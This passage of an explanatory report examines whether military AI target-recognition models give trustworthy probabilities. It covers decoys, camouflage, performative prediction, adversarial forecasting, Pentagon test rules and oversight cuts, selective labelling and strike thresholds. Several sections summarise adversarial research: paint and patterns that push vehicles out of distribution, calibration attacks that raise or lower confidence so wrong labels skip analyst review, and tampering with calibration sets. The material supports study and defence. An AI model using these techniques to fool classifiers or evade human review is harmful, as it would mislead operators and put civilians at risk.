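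The advantage may also be short-lived. Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, says in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", but that any one pattern would work only briefly because developers can retrain a classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Newdick adds that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Branka Marijan, one of the researchers France 24 interviewed, warns that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern may start flagging similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The enemy's paint would then have led to a new kind of false alarm, whose victims would probably be civilians.

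### Measured effects on recognition

Tests on photographs show that camouflage can make object detectors considerably less accurate. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch defense research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or multispectral covers designed to hide them from infrared and other sensors as well as the eye. They also retrained the detector with synthetic pictures, made either by using an image-editing model to add camouflage or by drawing black bars across the photographs. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how accurately the detector identifies vehicles and draws boxes around them.

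| Test photographs | Original training | With synthetic camouflage | With black bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| Branches and foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 | 58.6 |
| Nets | 60.4 | 74.8 | 68.5 |
| Multispectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 | 71.2 |

Synthetic camouflage recovered a little under half of the loss without any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles in the detector's training set. The score fell for multispectral covers, which the image editor couldn't imitate well, although the difference is small enough to be chance. After the researchers adjusted the editor using 14 pairs of images with and without such covers, the score for them rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when synthetic pictures made up half the training data. With that larger share, however, the score for all camouflage dropped to 64.9. An army that prepares for one disguise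 may therefore do worse against another that the enemy can choose instead.

These photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. Drone and satellite images show much less detail. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested 24 patterns designed to defeat a vehicle detector by digitally adding them to drone photographs of civilian traffic. The detector's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.38 on average.

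Most of the patterns, however, gave the vehicles away. Van Etten trained a second detector to look for the patterns themselves, and it scored 0.68 on average, better than the first detector had done on undisguised vehicles. This supports Newdick's point about hunting for stripes. But the second detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two patterns that looked very different from those in its training set, so a program that searches for camouflage is also exposed to distribution shift.

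Neither study compared confidence with accuracy, so the effect of real camouflage on calibration is still unknown. It may be smaller than the effect of decoys, because the model gives no confidence score to vehicles it misses. If the enemy in the earlier example hid half his launchers and used no decoys, 45 of 55 alerts (82%) would still be correct.

### Predictions that change what they predict

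Researchers first studied this kind of adaptation in civilian settings. Strategic classification deals with people who change a model's inputs to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances to look creditworthy. Decoys and camouflage fit this description because they change an object's appearance without changing what it is.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong, as when an army expects a raid and sends guards, so the raiders stay away. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, models of strategic classification usually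 start from what the other side wants, while performative prediction assumes only that small changes in the model lead to small changes in the data.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ), so retraining on those data returns the same model. They describe stability as calibration against the outcomes that follow from acting on a prediction, instead of against past outcomes.

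Suppose a model forecasts the chance of a raid on a depot, and the army posts guards in proportion to the forecast p. Without guards the chance is 60%, and every 10 points of forecast reduce it by 5 points, so

chance of a raid = 0.6 − 0.5p.

A model trained before there were any guards predicts a 60% chance of a raid. The army posts guards in response, which cuts the true chance to 30%. After retraining on the new data, the model predicts 30%, so the army withdraws some guards and the chance rises to 45%. With further retraining, the next forecasts are 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and they settle at 40%, where the forecast matches the frequency of raids.

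If the enemy reacts more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose the chance of a raid is 90% without guards and falls by 12 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. A forecast of 90% then stops all raids, the retrained model forecasts 0%, the guards leave, and the chance returns to 90%. A stable forecast exists at about 41%, but retraining doesn't lead there. For squared error, Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence here is that the true chance moves by less than one point for each point of forecast.

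An army may prefer a forecast that isn't stable. In the milder example, always forecasting 100% would reduce the chance of a raid to 10%. That forecast would be badly calibrated and would keep every guard at this depot, but it would make the depot safer than any other forecast would.

Sometimes no stable forecast exists. If the enemy raids a depot whenever its forecast risk is 50% or lower and never when it is higher, every forecast is wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that abrupt changes in behavior like the enemy's are common wherever people act on a threshold, as an army does if it guards only depots above a certain risk.

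They proved that mixing several models restores stability, however the data respond. A suitable learning algorithm produces a series of models whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among these models is then stable, up to an error that shrinks as the series gets longer. Against the enemy with the 50% threshold, a stable mixture would forecast 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The enemy would raid after every forecast of 50% and never after one of 50.1%. Raids would therefore occur half the time, and always giving any one forecast would not noticeably reduce the average squared error. The mixture would be stable but would provide almost no information about the next raid.

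When both armies use models, each army's data depend on the other's choices. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, neither side's model would change if it were retrained on the data that both models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its model, even after accounting for how the change would alter the data. Narang and colleagues consider the Nash equilibrium more informative, but it can be found efficiently only in some games.

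In the decoy example, the situation might stabilize with the detector giving every alert a 20% chance of being a launcher and the enemy still finding it worthwhile to field four decoys per launcher. Retraining on last month's alerts would produce 20% again. These probabilities would be calibrated, but they would not help the army tell the launcher from the decoys.

Such a balance could also end suddenly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model twice produces the same data, which is no longer true once the enemy has invented a better decoy. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of models, but the extended result still concerns averages over many rounds.

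### Small changes that alter only the confidence

An enemy who can tamper with a model's input may not need a decoy, because very small changes to an image can make a classifier choose the wrong label. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) examines changes that alter the classifier's confidence without changing the label. These attacks can make the classifier too confident or not confident enough, or make its confidence random.

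Attacks that change a model's confidence but not its labels are hard to notice because accuracy stays the same. They directly undermine abstention, in which the model refers low-confidence cases to analysts. An attacker can lower the confidence of correct labels, so that analysts have to review a large number of cases the model had right, or raise the confidence of wrong labels so that they pass without review. The tests altered ordinary photographs digitally, which requires more control over the image than an enemy can normally get by painting objects.

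Conformal prediction is vulnerable too, because an altered image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes too small to see can drastically reduce coverage. Robust conformal prediction restores the coverage guarantee for changes up to a chosen size ε. With the usual 90% target, the prediction set for an altered image contains the true label at least 90% of the time, whatever the attacker does within that limit. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) traces the method to Gendler and colleagues.

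The method works out how far a change of size ε could have moved each label's score, then includes every label that might have been in the set for the original image. The new set therefore contains every label in the original set, so it includes the correct label at least as often. In the earlier example, a set includes every label with a probability of at least 25%, and a vehicle has 60% for launcher, 30% for fuel truck and 10% for bus. If an attacker could have moved any probability by up to 15 points, the method must include every label with at least 10%, which adds bus to the set. If the attacker could have moved them by up to 25 points, the set must include every label the model uses.

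Much of the research tries to make the prediction sets smaller. Tighter limits on how far an attack can move a score do this, as do networks built so that their output can change only slowly with their input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead relates the strength of the attacks used in calibration to coverage under attacks of other strengths, and gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance. In its experiments, networks trained on attacked images also produced smaller sets.

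*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extends the guarantee to limited tampering with the calibration set, which matters if an enemy can plant misleading examples before a war. It also names several limits. The guarantee is an average, like ordinary coverage, so an attacker might concentrate on one class. He might also try to make the sets too large to be useful instead of making them wrong. Above all, ε describes a small change to an image. A net over a tank changes the image far more than that, and a decoy is a different object, so robust sets protect against neither.

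Some versions add random noise to the input, and it is then important to keep the noise secret. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each image, where earlier methods needed many. Its guarantee is an average over the noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

### Forecasting against an opponent

The same secrecy determines whether a forecaster can stay calibrated against an enemy who tries to prove him wrong. A deterministic forecaster, such as an ordinary trained network, always gives the same probability after the same history. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that an opponent can always make such a forecaster miscalibrated.

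Each day the forecaster states the probability of a raid. The enemy knows the forecasting rule and the history, so he can work out the forecast before he decides whether to raid. He raids whenever it is below 50% and stays at home otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the frequency of raids differs from each stated probability by at least as much, however long the war lasts. A cleverer rule doesn't help, because the enemy can work out its forecasts too.

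Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can escape by randomizing. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, describe the game. In each of T rounds, the forecaster chooses a probability while the opponent chooses whether the event happens, and then both see the two choices. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and every earlier round, but not the current random draw. The calibration error is

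Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|,

where the sum runs over all stated probabilities p, n(p) is the number of rounds with forecast p, and m(p) is the number of those in which the event happened. Divided by T, this is the equivalent of ECE with a separate bin for every forecast. The enemy in the argument above keeps it at 0.5 or more.

Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The enemy has to decide before the coin lands, so he can't raid only on the 49% days. In the long run, raids will be equally frequent after both forecasts. If he raids half the time, both forecasts are within a point of the true rate. If he raids more often, the forecaster can see from the record that the forecasts are too low, and raises them.

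Hart later used the minimax theorem of game theory to show why randomized forecasts can stay calibrated against any opponent. A forecaster who knew the opponent's probability of raiding would be calibrated by stating it. The theorem implies that some randomized method does about as well without knowing that probability.

### How fast the error falls

Over T rounds, the total error of Foster and Vohra's method grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average error per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains one way to get this rate. The forecaster uses only m different probabilities. A larger m reduces rounding error, which is about T/m, but leaves fewer rounds to correct each probability, which adds an error of about √(mT). The two errors are equal when m is about T^(1/3). With 1,000 rounds, that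 means about ten possible forecasts and, apart from a constant factor, an average error of about 10 percentage points. At this rate, halving the average error takes eight times as many rounds.

The exponent of 2/3 was the best known for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), and Zhang found the first efficient algorithm with an exponent below 2/3. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, about 0.6629. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the error after a million rounds by only 5%. Dagan and colleagues also proved that an opponent can force an error of at least about T^0.544, so the best possible exponent lies between about 0.544 and 0.6629.

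Under a less strict measure of calibration, the forecaster doesn't need to randomize. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) describes a deterministic method whose "calibration distance" after T rounds is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of outcomes. This distance is roughly the total amount the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. The bound allows an average change of 21 percentage points per forecast after 100 rounds, about 6 after 1,000 and 2 after 10,000.

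This doesn't contradict Oakes and Dawid. If raids always follow a forecast of 49.9% and never follow a forecast of 50.1%, each forecast is wrong by about 50 points when judged separately. But if the two forecasts are equally common, moving both by a tenth of a point, to 50%, makes them perfectly calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, get a similar result by letting the forecaster state a narrow interval, such as 49% to 51%, and scoring the forecast by whichever end is closer to the outcome.

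### Why calibration may still tell a commander little

War only partly meets the conditions of these theorems. The forecaster has to learn the outcome after every round, which often doesn't happen with targets. He also needs many rounds, which thousands of drone alerts might provide but a few major offensives do not.

Whether the enemy can see a forecaster's random draw before he acts depends on the decision. He has to place his decoys before a drone photographs them, so he can't respond to a draw that the software makes afterward. But if an army moves its guards according to the forecast, and enemy drones watch them arrive, he can choose where to raid after seeing the result. Gupta and Ramdas note that an opponent who sees the random draw can defeat a randomizing forecaster just as he defeats a deterministic one.

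Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only calibration. In the decoy example, a method that learns from past outcomes would soon lower the detector's estimate of 90% to about 20%, for launchers and decoys alike. To tell launchers from decoys, the army needs information that the decoys don't imitate, such as heat, movement or a radar return.

The army could run a separate forecaster for each kind of case, such as forest and town, so that the probabilities are calibrated for each kind. Each forecaster would then have fewer outcomes to calibrate on. At the T^(2/3) rate, dividing the outcomes equally among eight groups doubles the average error.

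A low average calibration error over many rounds can also hide a short run of serious failures. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for 990 rounds, and the enemy then raids in each of the next ten, despite a forecast probability of only 5% each time. The average calibration error over all 1,000 rounds is still only about one percentage point, although those ten raids may have begun an offensive.

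## Checking calibration before and during a war

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI, never mentions calibration. It covers how to test whether a system works under realistic combat conditions before units use it in combat. Test plans must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. Programs may add metrics that suit their mission, so a program could report its model's expected calibration error, but it could also pass without doing so.

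Two detectors can match on all three metrics and still differ greatly in calibration. If 75 of 100 alerts are right, precision is 75%, whether the detector gave each alert a confidence of 75% or 95%. Testers already record which alerts were right, so to tell the two detectors apart they would only have to save each alert's confidence as well.

The manual requires tests for several causes of miscalibration. Testers must hide one dataset from the developers and include examples in it that differ from the training data. They must also try to deceive the model, watch for changes in its incoming data, and plan how to monitor it in service. If they pool their results, however, good performance on familiar images can hide failures on unfamiliar ones.

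The manual excludes generative AI, including language models like the one that ranked targets in Maven, until test procedures for it mature. It also directs programs to a toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for checking projects against five ethical principles. One principle is that AI should be "reliable", which the manual defines partly as giving consistent and accurate outputs, but a model can meet that definition and still be overconfident.

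Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets broader goals. Its January 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether such weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries, and leaves detailed procedures to manuals like this one. The directive's scope is not always clear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes methods for the earlier tests, done during development, as "still emerging".

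### The offices that oversee testing

The Pentagon's independent test office lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. The division figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, add up to 89 authorized posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing another page of the same report, gives 126 as the number before the cuts. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

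GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Staff also told the auditors that they had gone about two months without access to the central store of test data, which anyone rechecking a model's results would need. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had taken all its public reports off its website, so the public can check even less.

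The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon says its reorganizations save money or help it move faster. The cuts leave fewer people to ask for a calibration figure, which the manual doesn't require, but they don't prove that any AI system went into service with poorly calibrated probabilities.

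Even a well-staffed office can test only the conditions it can reproduce. At a September 2022 Army workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared AI with radar. Radar engineers can draw on 80 years of gradual changes, tests and operators' experience when they decide what to test, while AI has little such history. Frase said that nobody fully understands how AI behaves in operational conditions, and recommended storing and sharing performance records from systems in service.

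Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described to the workshop a way to build prediction sets for overlapping groups, such as "forest", "night" and "armored vehicle". Coverage approaches its target in every group on a chosen list, even if the data shift unexpectedly. But like adaptive conformal inference, the method requires the true answer after each prediction, which is hard to get in war.

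### Why wartime outcomes make poor labels

An army usually learns the truth about only some of its model's alerts, and those aren't a random sample. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 vehicles a 90% probability of being targets, but only 700 are. Analysts then review each one and approve strikes on 660.

| | Targets | Other vehicles | Share that are targets |
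|---|---|---|---|
| Struck | 600 | 60 | 91% |
| Not struck | 100 | 240 | 29% |
| All alerts | 700 | 300 | 70% |

If the army checks only the vehicles it struck, it finds that 91% were targets, and the detector looks almost perfectly calibrated. But that figure measures the detector and the analysts together. If the army trusted it and dropped the analysts' second look to save time, only 70% of its strikes would hit targets.

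Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. If investigators examine only the strikes that drew complaints, the share of errors they find will be much larger than the share among all strikes. The army may also learn nothing about vehicles to which the model assigns 30% confidence, because it neither strikes nor inspects them.

The best remedy is to check a random sample of alerts, including some that led to no strike. In the example, a random sample of 100 alerts would contain about 70 targets, give or take five, which is enough to expose the problem. Statisticians can also give more weight to the kinds of alerts the army seldom checks, but only if it checks some of each kind. Both approaches take drone flights and analysts' time away from finding new targets.

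Even a random sample misleads if its labels are wrong, as when a crew records a destroyed decoy as a launcher.

### The Barisha strike

A US attack in Syria in 2019 shows how hard it can be to label a single case. On the night special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends about 300 meters away. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that most US surveillance was watching the compound. Project Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

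Barakat told NPR that the three were farm workers coming home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

An analyst checking Maven's calibration would first need to know what the software had predicted. The label "vehicle" would be correct regardless of who was inside, but whether the analyst counted "hostile vehicle" as correct would depend on whether they believed Barakat or the military. Shabibi's account doesn't give the software's label or its confidence. Outsiders also can't tell how typical the case is, because the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

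Shabibi also studied strikes in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer there, but total civilian harm can't be used to tell whether a model is calibrated. The number of mistaken strikes depends on both how many strikes there were and what share were wrong, and checking calibration also requires knowing the confidence behind each strike.

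| Strikes, all at 90% confidence | On targets | Mistaken | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | Exact |
| 400 | 360 | 40 | Exact |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | Overconfident by 15 points |

In the second row, mistaken strikes quadruple although the model remains perfectly calibrated. In the third, there are as many mistaken strikes as in the first, although the model has become much less reliable. Civilians also die near targets that the model identified correctly, which adds to the civilian death toll without affecting calibration. To judge the model, investigators would need its confidence in each case and what the vehicle turned out to be.

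### How many cases are enough

Even with good labels, a small sample can leave a serious error undetected. Suppose an army checks 30 independent cases to which its model assigned a 90% probability, and the model is right in 24 of them, or 80%. A perfectly calibrated model would get 24 or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the usual 5% threshold would not reject the claim that the model is calibrated. Yet the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

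The next table shows the same test for samples of different sizes. The last column gives the chance that the test detects overconfidence in a model that gives 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time.

| Cases checked | Fewest right answers that pass | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 12% |
| 30 | 24 | 39% |
| 100 | 85 | 87% |

Small samples are enough to detect very large errors. If the model is right only 25% of the time, as in the Air Force test that Simpson described, ten independent cases will reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. An army can therefore find out quickly that a model's accuracy has collapsed, but it may need months to detect a gap of ten points.

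The result also depends on the default assumption, which in the test above is that the model is calibrated. A cautious commander might instead demand evidence, at the same 5% level, that the model is right at least 90% of the time. The score of 24 out of 30 that passed the first test would fail this one, because with 30 cases only a perfect score is enough. A model that really is right 90% of the time gets a perfect score just 4% of the time.

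Disputed cases like Barisha can also change the result. With 24 cases clearly right, three clearly wrong and three in dispute, the success rate is 90% if the army counts the disputed ones as right and 80% if it counts them as wrong.

These calculations assume independent cases, but vehicles in one convoy share the same light, terrain and camouflage. If n cases come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

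n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred vehicles in ten convoys of ten are worth only about 18. An army also needs a separate sample for each condition it cares about, such as forest or night.

If a weekly calibration test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 weeks. Requiring stronger evidence each week before declaring a failure would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would take longer to catch a real change.

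### Spotting unfamiliar images

Without labels, an army can still check whether new images resemble the old ones. Out-of-distribution detection gives every image a familiarity score and flags those below a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence, which became a poor guide on satellite images under cloud. Other methods use the list of numbers with which the network describes an image internally. One common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

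d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the image's description, μ is the average description for a class, and Σ records how much the descriptions in that class usually vary and how they vary together. If a single feature averages 10 for tanks with a standard deviation of 2, a vehicle with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, and d² is 9.

Nathan Inkawhich of the Air Force Research Laboratory tested a confidence-based score on radar images in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023). For the results in the table, the classifier learned seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types from 25 images each, and the other three types served as unknowns. One version was also trained to give every label the same probability on about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, mostly of ships. The table gives the chance that a familiar image gets a higher score than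 an unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With the ship images |
|---|---|---|
| Three unknown vehicle types | 82% | 84% |
| Simulated targets on grass | 53% | 87% |
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 96% |
| Random noise | 21% | 99.5% |

After ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about noise than about real vehicles. The extra images fixed that almost completely, but they helped little with unknown military vehicles, the case that matters most in war. Unknown vehicles were also harder to spot when training images were scarce. Even with the ship images, the score for unknown vehicles was 67% with five training images per type and 56% with one.

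A detector with a score of 84% would be less useful in practice than the score implies. If the familiarity scores of known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of known vehicles will catch about 55% of unknown ones. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are of unknown types, the detector will flag about 98 known vehicles and 11 unknown ones, and miss the other nine.

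Choosing the threshold is difficult too, because developers don't know what the unknown vehicles will look like. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five MSTAR types and treated the other five as unknown. The network's confidence separated the two groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, the separation became much weaker, although the best threshold hardly moved. A developer who ran only the first test would have expected the detector to work.

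Lee and Kim propose comparing pairs of images by subtracting the internal description of one from that of the other. If both images have similar background clutter, the subtraction removes much of it. This should work best when the vehicles stand in similar surroundings, as they do in MSTAR but may not in a new theater.

Familiarity also doesn't show whether a label is correct. A known tank at a new angle may look unfamiliar even though the model labels it correctly, while the armed trucks described earlier look familiar even though the model mislabels them. Inkawhich reports a trade-off between recognizing known vehicles in new conditions and rejecting unknown ones. A flag is therefore a reason to look again, but it doesn't show what the new probability should be.

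### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods directly estimate how often a model is right on new, unlabeled images. The table lists several that Moreo reviews, with the main way each can fail.

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | Counts the new images above a confidence cutoff chosen on old data | Confidence stays high on wrong answers |
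| Difference of confidence | Learns from altered samples of old data how accuracy falls as average confidence falls | The real change differs from the alterations |
| Disagreement | Uses how often similar networks disagree as a sign of their error rate | The networks make the same mistakes |
| Reverse classification | Trains a second model on the new images, using the first model's labels, and tests it on old labeled images | New images look too different for the second model to recognize old ones |
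| LEAP | Estimates the new base rates and combines them with the old error rates | The classes no longer look the same |

For the first method, suppose a model is right on 85% of its old images. Developers find the cutoff that 85% of those images exceed, perhaps a confidence of 0.7. If only 60% of the images from a new theater exceed 0.7, they estimate accuracy there is 60%. Suppose every output in Simpson's test had a confidence of 0.9. With the same cutoff, the method would have estimated accuracy at 100%, when it was about 25%.

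LEAP can work well when only the base rates change, but accuracy may then be the wrong thing to estimate. When the detector described earlier moves from the range to the road, the share of its alarms that are right falls from 95% to 15%. An army that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved, because its overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to 95%. Accuracy rises because most vehicles on the road are not targets and the detector correctly ignores nearly all of them.

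These estimates are most useful as warnings. If separately trained networks start to disagree much more often, something has probably changed and the army should check some cases by hand. Continued agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

### Recalibrating in the field

*Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023), a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposes that units also correct models themselves as a matter of routine. When a model's estimates become uncertain for a particular enemy tank, for example, soldiers would collect and label new pictures of the tank, retrain the model on them and redeploy it. Moore writes that most systems at the front don't measure their uncertainty.

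To measure it, Moore borrows a method that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used to forecast river flow. It starts with the deployed model's predictions f(x) for cases whose true values are now known. One extra network, u(x), learns how far the truth tends to lie above the prediction, and another, l(x), learns how far it tends to lie below. The interval is

[f(x) − βl(x), f(x) + αu(x)],

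where α and β are numbers that stretch or shrink its two sides. With 100 labeled cases and a 90% target, developers choose α so that five true values lie above the interval and β so that five lie below. An unusually wide interval shows where the unit should collect more data.

The method suits predictions of quantities, such as the number of vehicles in a convoy. It doesn't transfer directly to labels, since the difference between "launcher" and "truck" is not a number. Moore reports no military experiments, so the proposal's value in combat is untested.

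The routine also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. In Simpson's test confidence was high, so soldiers who collected pictures only of doubtful cases would have had no reason to collect any. A unit should therefore also label a random sample of the cases where the model is confident. Somebody has to establish what those vehicles were, perhaps from a second sensor or a patrol. If soldiers label decoys as launchers, retraining will teach the model to do the same.

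A few new labels can still improve the probabilities if the unit combines them with older evidence. Suppose the model gave 30 new cases a 90% probability and was right on 24. Lowering 90% to 80% would match the new data, but with only 30 cases, that 80% has a standard error of about seven points. If the unit instead pooled the new cases with 100 old ones, of which 90 were right, the result would be 114 out of 130, or 88%. If it counted each old case as a tenth of a case, the result would be 82.5%. How much the old cases should count depends on how much the war has changed, which is hard to judge from 30 cases.

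Retraining requires more labels than recalibration. It changes the model itself, so the old temperature or conformal cutoff may no longer fit, and the unit needs separate labeled cases for training, calibration and testing. If the unit splits thirty cases evenly, it has ten for the test, which would catch an error of ten points only about one time in eight. The Department of Defense's manual requires test plans to state how often developers retrain a model and what tests follow. It also tells testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version, which a unit would need if the new model were worse.

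## What a wrong probability does to a commander's threshold

Commanders often have to act before anyone can establish whether a model is calibrated. The harm from a wrong probability then depends on how sure they want to be before they strike.

### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a target, C1 the cost of a wrongful strike and C2 the cost of letting a real target go. A strike is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C1. Holding fire has an expected cost of pC2. Striking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)C1 is less than pC2, which rearranges to

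p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 90%. Suppose a model gives a 91% probability that a vehicle is a target and the commander strikes, but the true probability is 25%, about the accuracy in the test that Simpson described. If a missed target counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful strike as 9, the expected harm from striking is 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, which is 27 times the 0.25 expected from holding fire.

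In general, if the threshold is t and the true probability is q, a wrong decision adds (C1 + C2) × |t − q| to the expected loss. The table uses the same values of C1 and C2 as before.

| Model's probability | True probability | Decision | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | Strike | 0 |
| 91% | 89% | Strike | 0.1 |
| 91% | 25% | Strike | 6.5 |
| 85% | 95% | Hold fire | 0.5 |

The seven-point error in the first row doesn't change the decision, because both probabilities are above the threshold. The two-point error in the second row does change it, but adds little to the expected loss. ECE gives equal weight to errors of the same size, so commanders also need to know how accurate the model's probabilities have been near their own threshold. With the losses assumed here, underconfidence can add at most 1 to the loss from a decision, while overconfidence can add up to 9.

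Someone has to choose C1 and C2, and the higher the threshold they imply, the more evidence an army needs to show that a model meets it. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99%. An army needs 29 independent cases without an error to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that a model is right at least 90% of the time, and 299 to show that it is right at least 99% of the time.

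Commanders should also allow for the chance that conditions have changed so much that the model has failed. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that it has identified a vehicle correctly, but only 25% of such identifications would be right after such a change. If the chance that the change has happened is above about 7%, the true probability falls below the 90% threshold. For an identification given 99%, a 13% chance is enough.

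Often the commander can also look again before deciding whether to strike. Suppose another drone pass would settle the question but add a loss of 0.5. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to strike at once above about 94%, hold fire below 50%, and send the drone in between. A model that wrongly gives 96% leads the commander to skip the pass that would have exposed the error. Time pressure also discourages a second look, because the target may drive away in the meantime. Once the loss from looking again exceeds 0.9, it isn't worthwhile at any probability.

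### Why the errors don't average out

A threshold selects a model's overestimates, so they don't cancel out with its underestimates over many decisions. Suppose every vehicle in a group has an 80% chance of being a target, but the model gives half of them 95% and the other half 65%. The model's average estimate is exactly right, but with a threshold of 90%, the army strikes only the vehicles given 95%, and 20% of those strikes are wrongful instead of the expected 5%.

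Errors can also have a common cause. If an army makes 100 independent strikes, each with a true 90% probability of being right, about ten will be wrongful, and the chance of more than 20 is below one in a thousand. Suppose instead that in nine campaigns out of ten the model is right 98% of the time, but in the tenth a new kind of decoy or a faulty sensor cuts this to 18%. The average is still 90%, so the model's 90% estimate is calibrated over many campaigns. But an army making 100 strikes in one campaign should expect either about two wrongful strikes or about 82.

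If any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of wrongful strikes among n is

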